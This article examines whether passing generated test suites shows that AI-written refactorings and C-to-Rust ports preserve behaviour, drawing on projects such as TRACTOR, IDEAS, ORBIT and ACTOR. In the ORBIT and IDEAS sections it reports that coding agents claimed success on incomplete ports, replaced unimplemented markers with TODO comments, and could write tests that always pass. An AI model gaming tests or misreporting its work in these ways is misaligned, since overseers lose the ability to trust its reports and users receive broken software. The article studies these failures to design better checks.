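# Generated test suites as a merge condition for AI-written code: what passing shows about preserved behaviour

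## What is a test gate for AI-written changes, and what is a pass meant to show?

A merge gate is a rule that keeps a change out of a program's main codebase until it passes stated checks. It is a test gate when those checks are automated tests, which run the program and compare what it does with an expected result. Software teams have long used test gates for code that their own programmers wrote and their colleagues read. AI models now rewrite, translate and reorganise large programs faster than people can read the result. One response is to rely more on tests, merging a change if it passes a large suite generated by a tool or a model. The team takes the pass as evidence that the program still behaves as it did before.

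Blocking a change that fails a test is uncontroversial, but it is harder to conclude anything from a change passing every test.

### How a change reaches the main codebase

Programmers keep source code in a repository, which records every past version. A team builds its product from one line of versions, called the main branch. A programmer, or an AI model working as a coding agent, normally edits a separate copy and then submits the changes as a pull request, which people can comment on and tools can check. Merging the pull request applies the changes to the main branch, and everybody else's later work builds on them.

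According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository owner can protect a branch and name the status checks that every pull request must pass before it is merged. A merge doesn't prove that the tests ran, because GitHub accepts a required check if its status is "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful". Anyone with write access can also set a check's status, unless the owner ties the check to a particular app, and administrators are exempt from the rule by default.

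A stricter ideal is the "Not Rocket Science Rule" from Graydon Hoare, known for the programming language Rust. *Making never break the build scale*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's engineering blog, explains that under this rule, software should automatically maintain a repository that never fails its tests. A script called a build-bot can enforce the rule by combining each pull request with the newest main branch and testing the result. This is necessary because two changes can each pass alone but fail together, even if they touch different files. Tannenbaum, in *Continuous Integration*, an account of practice at Google, calls this a mid-air collision and reports that it happens there on most days.

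Google does not run every test before a merge. Waiting for all of them would take too long, so most teams run only the fast, reliable tests before merging, run the rest afterwards, and accept that they will have to undo some changes. Later stages, such as releasing to a small share of users first, give further chances to catch problems. The gate in Tannenbaum's account is therefore one of several checks, and its users know that some faulty changes will pass it.

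### Tests, oracles and a parcel of 20 kg

An AI-written change can alter behaviour it was meant to preserve. Suppose a shipping company's program charges 5 for parcels up to and including 20 kg and 9 for anything heavier. An AI model is asked to tidy up the code without changing what it does, but its version charges 5 only for parcels below 20 kg, so a parcel of exactly 20 kg now costs 9. The difference in the source code can be a single character, "<" instead of "<=".

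| Parcel weight | Old version charges | New version charges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 5 | 5 |
| 20 kg | 5 | 9 |
| 30 kg | 9 | 9 |

A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose a suite has two tests, one that expects a price of 5 for a 10 kg parcel and one that expects 9 for a 30 kg parcel. The old and new versions of the program both pass. The change merges, and the next customer with a parcel of exactly 20 kg pays 9 instead of 5.

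Testers call the source of a test's expected result the oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of stimuli and observations. In their definition, a stimulus can be a typed value, a configuration setting or the contents of a database. An observation can be a printed number, a changed record, the running time or the power the machine drew. An oracle does not have to cover every case, and in practice it seldom does.

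The oracle might be a written specification or a person who knows the business. When a change should not alter behaviour, the old version is a candidate that is easier to obtain. Regression testing, which looks for things that used to work and no longer do, rests on what Barr and colleagues call an "implicit assumption" that the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing functions. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the regression oracle and say it is why research on automatic test generation has concentrated on regressions. A tool can run the old version and record its output, so nobody has to work out the expected results by hand.

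The drawback is that comparing with the old version shows only whether the two programs agree, not whether either is right. If the shipping company's published tariff gives the lower price to parcels *under* 20 kg, the old program had a bug and the AI model has accidentally fixed it. The new version is correct according to the tariff, but it has not preserved behaviour, because that means agreeing with the old version, including its bugs.

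The parcel suite misses the difference because it lacks the one input that would reveal it. A test can also have the right input but check the result too loosely. Harman and colleagues give an example in Python. A newly created product should start with an empty list of supplier locations, but the test checks only that `not` applied to the list is true. Python evaluates this as true for both an empty list and `None`, the marker for a missing value, so a program that wrongly produces `None` passes. They call a pass that should have been a failure a false negative, and warn that such tests give a false sense of security. In the parcel program, a test at exactly 20 kg that checked only for a price above zero would have the same defect.

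### Which changes should leave behaviour alone

Refactoring is the standard example of a change meant to preserve behaviour. It reorganises code to make it easier to read or extend. A port rewrites the program in another language. *A Survey of Software Refactoring* (Mens and Tourwé, 2004) counts moving code to a different language among the uses of restructuring, the broader activity that includes refactoring. Upgrading a dependency, a library that someone else maintains, may change hardly any of a team's own code, but the team usually wants its program to behave as before. An optimisation should change only how long the program takes.

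New features and bug fixes differ from refactorings and ports because they are meant to change behaviour. Barr and colleagues separate the cases by what happens to the oracle. A new feature keeps the old expectations and adds some. A changed requirement overturns old expectations for at least one input, so the team has to replace them. A bug fix leaves the *desired* behaviour unchanged, but the old program doesn't show that behaviour where it was wrong. For all these changes, a comparison with the old version needs a list of permitted differences. For a refactoring or a port, that list should in principle be empty. A generated suite looks so attractive there because the old version's behaviour on any input shows what the new version should do.

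Mens and Tourwé point out that some refactorings invalidate existing tests even though behaviour stays the same, because the tests rely on the structure that the refactoring changes. For example, renaming a function breaks every test that calls it by its old name, so someone must edit the tests along with the code. A gate gives the cleanest comparison when the same tests run unchanged on the old and new code.

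### What counts as behaviour

William Opdyke, whose doctoral dissertation introduced the term refactoring, gave the classic definition of preserved behaviour, which is that the same set of input values should give the same set of output values before and after the change. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021), a review of 28 studies of ways to check preservation, quotes this definition. Opdyke's dissertation lists conditions to check before the change, for instance that no two classes will end up with the same name, and does not propose to establish preservation by testing.

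With a little notation the definition shows where the choices lie. Let *x* stand for everything that can influence a run, including settings and stored data, and let *observe* stand for the list of effects that somebody has decided to compare. The new version preserves behaviour if

observe(old, *x*) = observe(new, *x*) for every *x*.

A test suite checks this equation for some values of *x*. Whoever writes the suite also decides, often without noticing, what goes into *observe*.

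*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly full list of what a change must preserve. The new program must still compile, and other code that uses it must get the same return values, printed output, errors and visible changes of state from the functions that both versions share. The paper's examples are bugs in the automatic refactoring tools of popular code editors, and no AI model made the changes. In one example, Eclipse moved a function one level down in a class hierarchy. The function called "the parent's version" of another function, and after the move the parent was a different class. The program still compiled, but it printed 20 instead of 10.

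In another case, the original program read the first item of a list only if a condition held. The editor IntelliJ IDEA moved the code into a new function and passed the item as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before calling a function, so the new program read the item every time and crashed when the list was empty. Gheyi and colleagues note that even experienced IntelliJ developers could not understand the problem from the first bug report.

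Their collection holds 226 such bugs. In 185 of them, the resulting code no longer compiled, which any gate would stop. The other 41 compiled but behaved differently, and for each the researchers supplied one test, between 8 and 23 lines long, that passes on the original code and fails on the result. So these faults are easy to expose once someone knows where they are. But the programs are at most 28 lines long, and finding such faults in a real codebase is likely to be harder.

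Preserving behaviour can involve more than keeping outputs and errors the same. Mens and Tourwé argue that Opdyke's definition is too narrow for many uses. In real-time software, such as a controller that must respond within a fixed time, a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. Software embedded in a small device may have to stay within limits on memory and power, and safety-critical software must preserve specific safety properties.

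Refactoring can change how much energy a program uses without changing its output. *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (Wang, Li and Tan, 2026) compared Java programs before and after refactoring. In one case, a loop that collects the names of all programmers in a list became a "stream pipeline", a more compact way to write the same thing. The new version produced the same output but used between 12% and 27% more energy, depending on the length of the list. Of 384 controlled comparisons of this kind, 199 (51.8%) showed a statistically significant increase or decrease in energy use. Among 481 real refactoring changes from GitHub projects, only 36 (7.5%) did, though two thirds of those 36 differed by at least 10%. Most of the real refactorings therefore made no detectable difference to energy use, but a test suite that compares only outputs would also have passed the ones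 that did.

A team also can't settle the list by looking up what the program's documentation promises. *Software Engineering at Google* describes Hyrum's Law: once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour that users can observe, whatever its owners promised. The book gives the example of the order in which a program lists the members of a set. For some kinds of set, this order looks arbitrary, and most programmers know not to rely on it. But a library may copy the members into a reply that it sends over a network, and the program that receives the reply may come to depend on their order without anyone having decided that it should. Some languages shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this, but the book reports that some code uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

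Tests that compare everything will fail over differences that affect nobody, and people will learn to ignore the failures. But if the tests compare only documented outputs, they will pass some changes that break users' own programs. No complete list exists of what users rely on, and for a widely used program, even the maintainers could not write one.

### From a pass to a belief

Mens and Tourwé stated the inference behind test gates long before AI models wrote code. They wrote that if a team has an extensive set of tests and all of them still pass after a refactoring, there is "good evidence" that the refactoring preserves behaviour. They offered this as a pragmatic approach alongside formal proof. Harman and colleagues similarly say that code from language models should come with verifiable assurance that it does not "regress the properties of the original code".

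What a pass shows depends largely on what makes the suite "extensive". A large number of tests is easy to reach, because a generator can produce thousands. A parcel suite with one test at every whole kilogram from 1 to 40, except 20, has 39 tests. All of them pass on both versions, but they provide no more evidence about a 20 kg parcel than the original two tests did. Another measure of extent is coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, which also has limits.

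It also matters which version of the code the expected results came from. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) points out that many generators based on language models receive the changed code and treat it as correct. Given the new parcel program, such a tool could write a test that expects a price of 9 at exactly 20 kg. The test would pass, but that would be no evidence that the old price had been preserved.

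A test gate can filter out some bad changes and provide evidence about the ones it lets through, but success at one job does not guarantee success at the other. A suite is useful as a filter if it sometimes fails for good reason, and it can miss some bad changes if later checks can catch them. To serve as evidence, a pass has to justify a belief about the change being merged. Tannenbaum's chapter treats tests in both ways, recommending a deliberately incomplete set before merging and also crediting continuous integration as a whole with "proof that the application is good to progress to the next stage".

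Some invented numbers show how far the two can come apart. Suppose that an AI model submits 100 refactorings, that 20 of them change behaviour, and that the suite stops 15 of the 20 and no good ones. Of the 85 that merge, 5 are broken, about 6%. Now suppose that a less careful model submits 100 refactorings of which 60 change behaviour, to a suite that detects only a quarter of such faults. This gate also stops 15 and merges 85, but 45 of those are broken, more than half. In general, if a share *b* of the changes break something and the suite stops a share *c* of the broken ones, then the broken share among merged changes is

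*b*(1 − *c*) / (*b*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *b*).

The team that runs the gate can see only the share of changes that failed, which is the product of *b* and *c*, and not either value separately. In both cases, the log shows 15 failures in 100 changes. If people also read every change, they have a second way to find faults. If the suite has replaced that reading, a log with few failures can mean either that the model rarely breaks existing behaviour or that the suite has no test at 20 kg.

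## Who proposes such gates, and what do they require?

The most detailed proposals are for porting old C programs to Rust, a newer language. There is a strong reason to port more code than anyone could review line by line.

### A plan to port 100 million lines

The reason is security. C lets a program write past the end of a list, or keep using memory after giving it up. An attacker who can trigger such an error may be able to take over the machine. In *The Great Refactor* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry estimate that memory errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in code written in C and its relative C++. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could make such errors unless the programmer has marked it "unsafe".

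Bradley and Sastry want a new non-profit organisation to port 100 million lines of open-source code to Rust with AI before 2030, for about $100 million. They favour libraries that a lot of software depends on and hardly anyone maintains. An ideal candidate also has "sufficient test coverage to validate translation correctness". These criteria tend to conflict, since a library that a few volunteers maintain in their spare time is less likely to have a thorough test suite. For many of the libraries most in need of porting, somebody would probably have to generate the missing tests first.

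The organisation would build a "validation engine" to assess automatically whether a port is functionally equivalent to the original. The engine is meant to go beyond unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, and AI-assisted fuzzing, which runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs. Bradley and Sastry do not explain how it would do so. Finally, security and Rust experts would review the output with the help of AI tools.

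The budget of a dollar a line limits how much that final layer can do. Bradley and Sastry expect about 70% of the money to go on expert staff. If an expert costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), that share pays for 280 years of their work. Even if the experts did nothing but review, each would have to get through about 1,600 lines every working day. At that pace they could read little of the code closely, and most of the assurance would have to come from the automated checks.

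The plan does not appear to have a funder. Its web page still includes a call for people to build the project, and daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, lists securing the $100 million among the remaining challenges.

### Is checking easier than writing?

Bradley and Sastry concede that even extensive automated tests "may not be sufficient to have confidence in the equivalence" of a full port. But they argue that research on the discriminator-generator gap suggests software can automatically verify that a port matches the original. This gap is the observed difference between how well a model produces outputs and how well it judges them. They would also port in small steps and have experts check the work at key milestones.

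A model that judges code better than it writes code may still miss a quarter of the faults. Equivalence is also hard to judge. Anyone can confirm that two versions differ on a 20 kg parcel by running both, but no single input can confirm that they never differ.

*ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a C-to-Rust system of the same name, also found that coding agents working without special guidance often reported success on incomplete ports. In the paper's experiment, the agent's output compiled and passed its tests, but it covered only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases. Some open-source models, when asked to fill in a function, replaced the marker showing it was unimplemented with a "TODO" comment.

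ORBIT catches that trick with ordinary software rather than a model, by searching each function for such markers and comments. With this and other checks in place, 22 of 24 ported programs passed their tests. So simple mechanical checks can catch gross omissions, but Bradley and Sastry also need checks that catch subtle differences in a complete port.

An experiment at the chipmaker Intel further supports their reply. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe using their translation tool, IDEAS, to port a program built on libgit2, a library that implements the version-control system Git. The C code ran to about 112,000 lines. They deliberately did not use the existing tests, to find out how hard the result would be to repair afterwards. The port cost about 55 cents for each of some 4,600 pieces, or roughly $2,500 in all. It compiled, and the basic help command worked,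 but the command `git blame` crashed immediately. In one place the port compared two memory addresses when it should have compared the values stored there. The model had also left several file-handling functions as empty stubs.

A developer working with a second AI model found and fixed these faults for about $6.50 and eight hours of work, far less than a new port would have cost. But crashes are easy to notice, and the repair ended once a benchmark script ran without crashing and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on one repository. Those checks leave much of the library's behaviour untested.

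### Judging a port by test vectors

Intel did this work for TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), a research programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced in 2024. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* (2024), the programme aims to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality and style that a skilled developer would produce. Unlike the Great Refactor, TRACTOR has funding, and one team from four universities received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, 2025).

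Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tests the results. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) counts a port as functionally correct if it behaves like the original on every "test vector". Each vector records the input for one run, such as typed input and settings, and the expected output, including printed text, error messages and the exit code. For a library, it records the input state and the expected output state. An extended form also covers files that the program creates, changes or deletes.

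The laboratory's staff write the vectors by hand or with a language model, and their software then confirms that the C program behaves as each vector records. The C program therefore determines the expected results, whoever drafted the test. Translation tools receive the C code without the vectors. The laboratory releases some of the C programs to the competing teams six months before an evaluation and keeps others hidden, so a team can't tune its tool to all of them. Okhravi and colleagues call correctness "bounded by the coverage of the test suite" and don't claim logical equivalence.

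The errors that motivate these ports include operations whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. A compiler may do anything with them. Okhravi and colleagues want a port to copy whatever the compiled C program reliably does, even in these cases, but for now they leave vectors that trigger known undefined behaviour out of the automatic score and assess them informally. A perfect score therefore doesn't cover these inputs, which are the kind an attacker would look for.

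For those inputs, a port could reproduce the old fault or stop with an error message. Stopping would be safer but would no longer match the original. Okhravi and colleagues don't settle which choice is best, but they regard changing behaviour without involving a developer as the most dangerous option. So a port made for security needs a list of permitted differences after all.

The laboratory also scores safety, style and performance. One team's port shows why comparing outputs is not enough. It contained a safe Rust function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to pass calls to it. Instead, the wrapper did the whole computation itself and never called the safe function. The port could have passed a test that compared only outputs, even though it had none of the intended security benefit.

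### A gate at every step

TRACTOR scores translation tools but doesn't control what anybody merges. IDEAS uses tests as a gate while it translates. It ports a C program one function or data structure at a time, starting with the pieces that others depend on. It replaces each C piece with the Rust version, adding a wrapper so that the remaining C code can still call it, and then runs all available tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, IDEAS has the model translate the piece again from scratch; otherwise it moves on to the next piece. Ordinary software controls where the model's output goes, so the model can't edit an outside test suite that its code fails.

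If a program lacks good tests, a separate AI agent that sees the C project but none of the port can write them. Arvinte and Cornelius tried this on 68 C libraries. They told the model Claude Mythos Preview to reach 100% branch coverage, which means the tests make every decision in the code go each possible way. Coverage averaged 88%, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. No project in the experiment had more than 3,500 lines, and they regard codebases of millions of lines as an open problem.

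They also measured how much test results help the translating model. On 80 TRACTOR programs with expert-written tests, GPT-5.4 produced 63 ports that passed every test without feedback and 70 with feedback from the experts' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 73 to 75. Feedback from the generated tests did no worse, and Arvinte and Cornelius conclude that these tests are as informative to a translator as the experts' own. But the experiment left little room to detect a difference, because the experts' tests added only seven fully passing ports for GPT-5.4 and two for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

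The same results show why the required pass rate matters. Without feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 99% of the individual tests across its 80 ports, but 7 of the ports failed at least one test. A gate that required 99% across the whole set would have accepted all seven.

IDEAS is less strict about its tests of data conversion. For each data structure, the model writes functions that convert data from the C form to the Rust form and back, and in the same answer it writes tests that check whether the data come back unchanged. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model may write converters that do nothing or tests that always pass.

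### Who controls the tests, and what else must hold

Google has applied similar checks to software it uses. Its *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that the library has about 3,000 lines and that engineers had to correct parts of the Rust code written by Google's Gemini model. The team used differential testing, which runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their behaviour. The two versions had to produce bit-identical images from more than 30 million real GIF files. Six days of fuzzing added 200 million runs and uncovered two faults in the old C code, one of which let the program write outside its allotted memory. Google has since replaced the C version in its production systems.

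Other companies add checks that do not depend on tests. GitHub used automated testing and human review when it ported more than 800,000 lines of its Copilot coding assistant's software, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Runtime Verification, which specialises in mathematical proofs about software, chose a Linux kernel function where two vulnerabilities of the same kind were found sixteen years apart. Its method is to rewrite the code in safe Rust, show that the new version behaves like the old one, and then prove that this class of bug is absent.

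Four of these efforts give enough detail to compare their conditions.

| | Great Refactor | TRACTOR | IDEAS | giflib port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests? | The library's developers; a validation engine adds checks | Lincoln Laboratory, by hand or with a language model | Experts or a separate AI agent | Real GIF files and a fuzzer supply the inputs |
| Which version sets the expected results? | Old | Old | Old | Old |
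| Does the code's writer see them? | Not specified | Tools do not receive the vectors | The results guide new attempts | The comparison accompanies repeated repairs |
| Who may change them? | Not specified | Lincoln Laboratory | Not the translating model, except for its own round-trip tests | Not reported |
| What pass rate is necessary? | Not specified | Every vector | Every available test, at each step | Identical images |
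| What else must hold? | Experts approve the code | Separate scores for safety, style and performance | The core compiles without unsafe code | Existing C programs can still call the library |

None of these efforts makes a generated suite the only condition for accepting a port. The Great Refactor, GitHub and Runtime Verification also require experts or proofs to support the result.

In TRACTOR and IDEAS, passing the tests counts as sufficient evidence that behaviour stayed the same. TRACTOR counts a port as functionally correct if it matches every test vector, and IDEAS keeps a piece in the program if it passes every available test. Their other conditions reveal hardly anything about preserved behaviour, since a port of the parcel program could compile without unsafe code, read well and run fast but still charge 9 for a parcel of exactly 20 kg. The giflib port is a similar case. Engineers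 corrected its code, but the published evidence that it behaves like the original is the comparison on real and fuzzed files.

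## How are large suites generated, and where do the expected results come from?

Test generators differ mainly in how they choose inputs, but for a merge gate, the source of the expected results matters at least as much. The faulty version of the parcel program can pass a suite that runs it at exactly 20 kg if the expected price came from that same version.

### Recording what the old version does

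A characterization test records what existing code does, so that a later change in behaviour makes the test fail. Michael Feathers, who coined the term, gives a recipe for writing one in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, which alvarogarcia7 (2016) quotes in *quote characterization tests*. The programmer writes a test with an expected result that is sure to be wrong, runs it, and replaces the expected result with the actual one from the failure message. For the parcel program, the first draft might say that a 20 kg parcel costs 999. The failure message shows 5, so the programmer replaces 999 with 5.

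In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers calls such tests "descriptions of what we have rather than statements of correctness". An older article by Feathers (2002) uses "test covering" for a set of tests that hold the behaviour of existing code fixed while programmers work on it.

Software can do the recording on a much larger scale. A tool logs every function's inputs and outputs while the old program runs, and later replays the inputs on the new version. But a recording contains expected results only for inputs that somebody ran. If the old program still works, a team can also run it on any new input from a generator to get the expected result.

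### One input, two expected results

For a parcel of exactly 20 kg, a tool will write a test that expects 5 if it runs the old program, or 9 if it runs the AI-written version.

| Test for a 20 kg parcel | Result on the old version | Result on the new version | Effect of running it only on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 5, recorded from the old version | Pass | Fail | The gate blocks the change |
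| Expects 9, generated from the new version | Fail | Pass | The change merges |

Harman and colleagues give formal definitions that separate the two cases. Call the proposed change *R* and the version it started from its parent. A *hardening test* for a version passes on that version and would rightly fail on at least one possible next version. A *catching test* for *R* fails on *R*. Tests can also fail for bad reasons, so a catch counts as strong only if the oracle agrees that the test should fail. A test *t* is a strong regression-catching test for *R* if

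*t* passes on the parent, *t* fails on *R*, and the oracle says that *t* should fail on *R*.

The test that expects 5 meets all three conditions. It was a hardening test for the old version, and the faulty change made it a catching test. A gate for refactorings needs many hardening tests for the old version, in the hope that a faulty change will turn some of them into catching tests.

The test that expects 9 passes on the new version, so it cannot catch the change. It can also do harm later, because it will fail if a programmer corrects the price back to 5.

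Many generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. Harman and colleagues call the result the "Regression Only Trap", since such tests cannot catch faults that the current code already contains. If a tool generates the suite from the proposed change and keeps only the tests that pass on it, the merge gate will rerun those tests on the same code and block the change only if a test is unstable.

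Running each generated test on the parent version as well would fix this with little extra work. Harman and colleagues advise always doing so, and say that current tools tend not to. They treat a test that fails on the parent and passes on the change as a possible sign of a fix or an improvement. For a refactoring, the same pattern is a warning, because the two versions should agree. The test that expects 9 fails on the old parcel program, which reveals that the price has changed.

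They also want an engineer to check each generated test before it joins the permanent suite, since it may preserve a fault that nobody has noticed. They make an exception for disposable tests, such as those that a tool generates to detect any change in behaviour after one refactoring and then discards. Such a suite can be very large because nobody has to read or maintain it. There is usually time to build one, because a pull request waits about eight hours, by their estimate, for its first comment from a human reviewer.

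### How tools choose inputs

Randoop, a tool for Java, builds tests by stringing together random calls to a program's functions. It runs each sequence as it grows and extends the ones that ran without an error. EvoSuite, also for Java, treats test writing as a search. It starts with random tests, scores them by how much of the code they execute and how close they come to reaching the rest, then combines and alters the best ones over many rounds. Pynguin applies similar methods to Python, where it often has to guess what type of value a function accepts because the code does not specify it.

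Once these tools find an input, they mostly take the expected result from the program they are running. Harman and colleagues group EvoSuite with symbolic execution tools such as Klee, which work out from the source code which inputs lead down each path, and with several generators based on language models. All of these tools use an existing version of the program as the oracle, so their tests are hardening tests for that version.

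A tool that searches for coverage can easily miss the 20 kg parcel. The program's only decision is whether the weight is at most 20 kg, and parcels of 10 kg and 30 kg cover both outcomes. Once the search has found those two, trying a third weight would not increase coverage.

A language model may well generate a test at 20 kg, because programmers write a great deal about testing at boundaries. CoverUp, a test generator for Python, gives a model a piece of code, lists the lines that no test has executed yet, and prompts it for tests that reach them. It then runs those tests. If one fails or adds no coverage, CoverUp reports this to the model and prompts it to try again.

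This loop can remove the most useful tests. Suppose the new parcel program still has the old comment "up to and including 20 kg". A model that reads it may write a test that correctly expects a price of 5 at 20 kg. The tool runs the test on the new version, gets 9 and reports the failure to the model. The model then changes the expected price to 9, or the tool drops the test. Running the loop on the old version avoids the problem, because the correct test passes there and is kept.

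### Rules in place of recorded answers

In a property-based test, a person or a model writes a rule that should hold for all inputs, so the test does not need an expected result for each one. A library such as Hypothesis for Python generates many inputs and checks the rule on each. If an input breaks the rule, the library searches for a simpler one that also breaks it, which makes the fault easier to understand.

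The rule is now the oracle, and it usually constrains the output much less than the old program does. For example, a sensible rule for parcels is that a heavier parcel never costs less than a lighter one. Both the old version and the faulty one satisfy this rule at every weight, so a library could test 20 kg a thousand times without detecting the fault.

Some rules are strong enough to detect the change. For example, "the new price equals the old price at every weight" would fail at 20 kg. But checking that rule requires running the old version, so the test is a form of differential testing.

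Fuzzing has a similar limit when used alone. According to Harman and colleagues, fuzzers such as AFL normally rely on an "implicit oracle", a short list of things no program should do, such as crash or run out of memory. Neither parcel program crashes, so an ordinary fuzzer would pass both.

### Fuzzing two versions in different languages

Differential fuzzing runs the old and new versions on inputs generated by a fuzzer and uses the old version's outputs as the expected results. When the code has been ported to another language, the two versions first need a way to exchange data. For example, a list of prices is laid out differently in memory in Go and in Rust, so neither program can read the other's list directly.

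Eniser, Zhang and colleagues solved this for many kinds of data with a tool called Flourine, described in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*. A language model translates a C or Go program into Rust. The fuzzer then generates an input for the Rust version and converts it to JSON, a text format most languages can read, so that the original program can load it. Flourine runs both programs and compares their complete final states, so it also detects when a function has changed stored data without returning anything. If the versions differ, the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. Flourine accepts a translation if five minutes of fuzzing reveal no difference.

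Five language models from 2023 and 2024 produced acceptable ports in 21% to 47% of attempts on 408 samples from seven open-source projects. Current models would surely do better, but the method was also limited. In 52.6% of the failures, the tool could not convert the data, so nobody learned whether the port was right. Another 40.3% were real differences in behaviour, and the remaining 7% or so did not compile. Eniser and colleagues also excluded code that uses concurrency, the network or files, which rules out much of what real programs do.

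Random inputs work badly for functions deep inside a program. Such a function may require two lists of equal length, for example, and most random pairs would break that condition. In *SYZYGY*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by running the whole C program and recording the inputs each internal function received, which are valid because the program produced them. A language model then wrote code to convert the recorded data from C to Rust, along with a test that compared the results.

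Shetty and colleagues used the method to port Zopfli, a compression library with about 3,000 lines and 98 functions, to Rust. The recordings came from 26 inputs to the library's main function, which together executed 88% of its lines. The Rust version of each function had to match the recordings before the tool moved on to the next function. They then ran the finished port on a million random inputs, some of which crashed it. They traced the crashes to one function that had passed its recorded tests, and attributed the miss to the less thorough inputs used earlier. After a small repair, the port passed all million tests.

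Those final tests compared compression ratios, which depend only on the size of the output, so a port that produced incorrect output of the right size would have passed.

### An agent that tests its own port

Flourine and Syzygy follow a fixed procedure, while ACTOR, the system Schesch and Ernst present in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, gives an AI agent more freedom. ACTOR comes from Amazon and the University of Washington and consists mostly of two sets of instructions for off-the-shelf coding agents.

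The first set of instructions requires the agent to translate a C project into Rust that produces byte-identical output, without fixing bugs in the original. In the second step, an agent tests the port against the C code. For a library, it writes tests that load both versions, call the same functions with the same inputs and check that the outputs match. The agent chooses the inputs itself, starts with the simplest functions, and fixes any mismatch by changing the Rust code.

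Schesch and Ernst then scored the ports on tests that the agents had never seen. On 338 cases from the TRACTOR benchmark, 325 ports passed with the testing step and 230 without it. Of the 95 additional passes, 92 came from configurations of a single program, SPHINCS+, which computes digital signatures and makes up 128 of the cases. Among the other 210 cases, the testing step raised the number of passes from 194 to 197.

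SPHINCS+ is unusually easy to test because its output must match bit for bit, and even simple tests fail unless the port follows the algorithm exactly. The parcel fault is much harder to find because it changes the result at only one weight.

Some of ACTOR's remaining failures are of that harder kind. In two cases, the C program silently cut off long input, while the Rust version processed all of it. In two others, the C program accepted invalid input that began with a number, while the Rust version reported an error. Schesch and Ernst say the Rust behaviour is arguably better, but the agent had instructions to reproduce the original's faults. The agent's tests evidently did not include inputs that would have shown these differences. Schesch and Ernst warn that these tests tend to cover what the agent already understands about the C code.

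A second benchmark, CRUST-Bench, shows how much a score can depend on the oracle. Using only its own tests, ACTOR passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 56 of 87 projects. When it could use the benchmark's tests to repair its code, it passed on 82. Schesch and Ernst inspected the 26 projects that made up the difference and found real translation errors in only 5. In the other 21, the benchmark's tests required something that could not be derived from the C code.

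One C library, for instance, prints a line break after each entry. The library's own test passes because it compares only the beginning of the output. The benchmark's test requires an exact match with text that has no line break, so it fails a port that copies the C program perfectly. The people who adapted these tests from C to Rust by hand had unintentionally replaced the C program as the oracle.

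### How much of a program do recorded tests reach?

*Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2024) describes Oxidizer, a tool used to port seven open-source Go projects to Rust, the largest with about 6,600 lines and 369 functions. Oxidizer logs the inputs and outputs of every Go function while the project's own unit tests run, then replays the inputs on the corresponding Rust function. A function counts as validated if every output matches the logged one. A function that the unit tests never call counts as not validated, because there are no inputs to replay.

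On average, the tool validated 73% of a project's functions, ranging from 63% to 86%. In the project with the lowest figure, a third of the functions had no test coverage, so no port could have scored much above 67%. In two other projects, the unit tests executed every statement, yet 19% and 14% of the functions still failed to match. Across the projects, some failures were translation errors, such as a call to the wrong function. Other failures occurred even though the translation was correct, because the function used random numbers.

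A better model would avoid many of the translation errors, but it would not help with functions that the original tests never call. Old code that needs porting often has worse tests than these projects.

Even a validated function has passed only a fairly narrow check. Oxidizer tests each Rust function separately, using the original Go versions of any other functions that the Rust function calls. This makes faults easier to locate, but it does not show that the Rust functions work together. When the Go function reports an error, the Rust function only has to report an error too, even if the message is different. A program that uses the message to decide what to do next could therefore break even though every function has passed.

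### Where the old version is a poor oracle

When a change is meant only to preserve behaviour, the old version is an unusually good source of expected results. It produces an output for every input it can process, including undocumented cases, and the AI model that wrote the new version had no influence on those outputs.

Comparing the new version's behaviour with the old version's cannot distinguish a fixed bug from a new one, so someone has to decide which it is. Schesch and Ernst leave automating that decision to future work.

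In other cases the old version has no single expected result. Three of ACTOR's failures involved C programs with undefined behaviour, one of which wrote past the end of an array. A result recorded from such a program on one machine may be wrong for the same code on another.

Randomness causes a similar problem. One function in the Go-to-Rust study shuffles a list. Oxidizer translated it correctly, but two correct versions will usually produce different orders. Within one language, a tester can often start both versions from the same seed, the number that determines the random sequence. Go and Rust generally produce different sequences from the same seed, so a port needs a weaker check, such as checking that the result contains every item exactly once.

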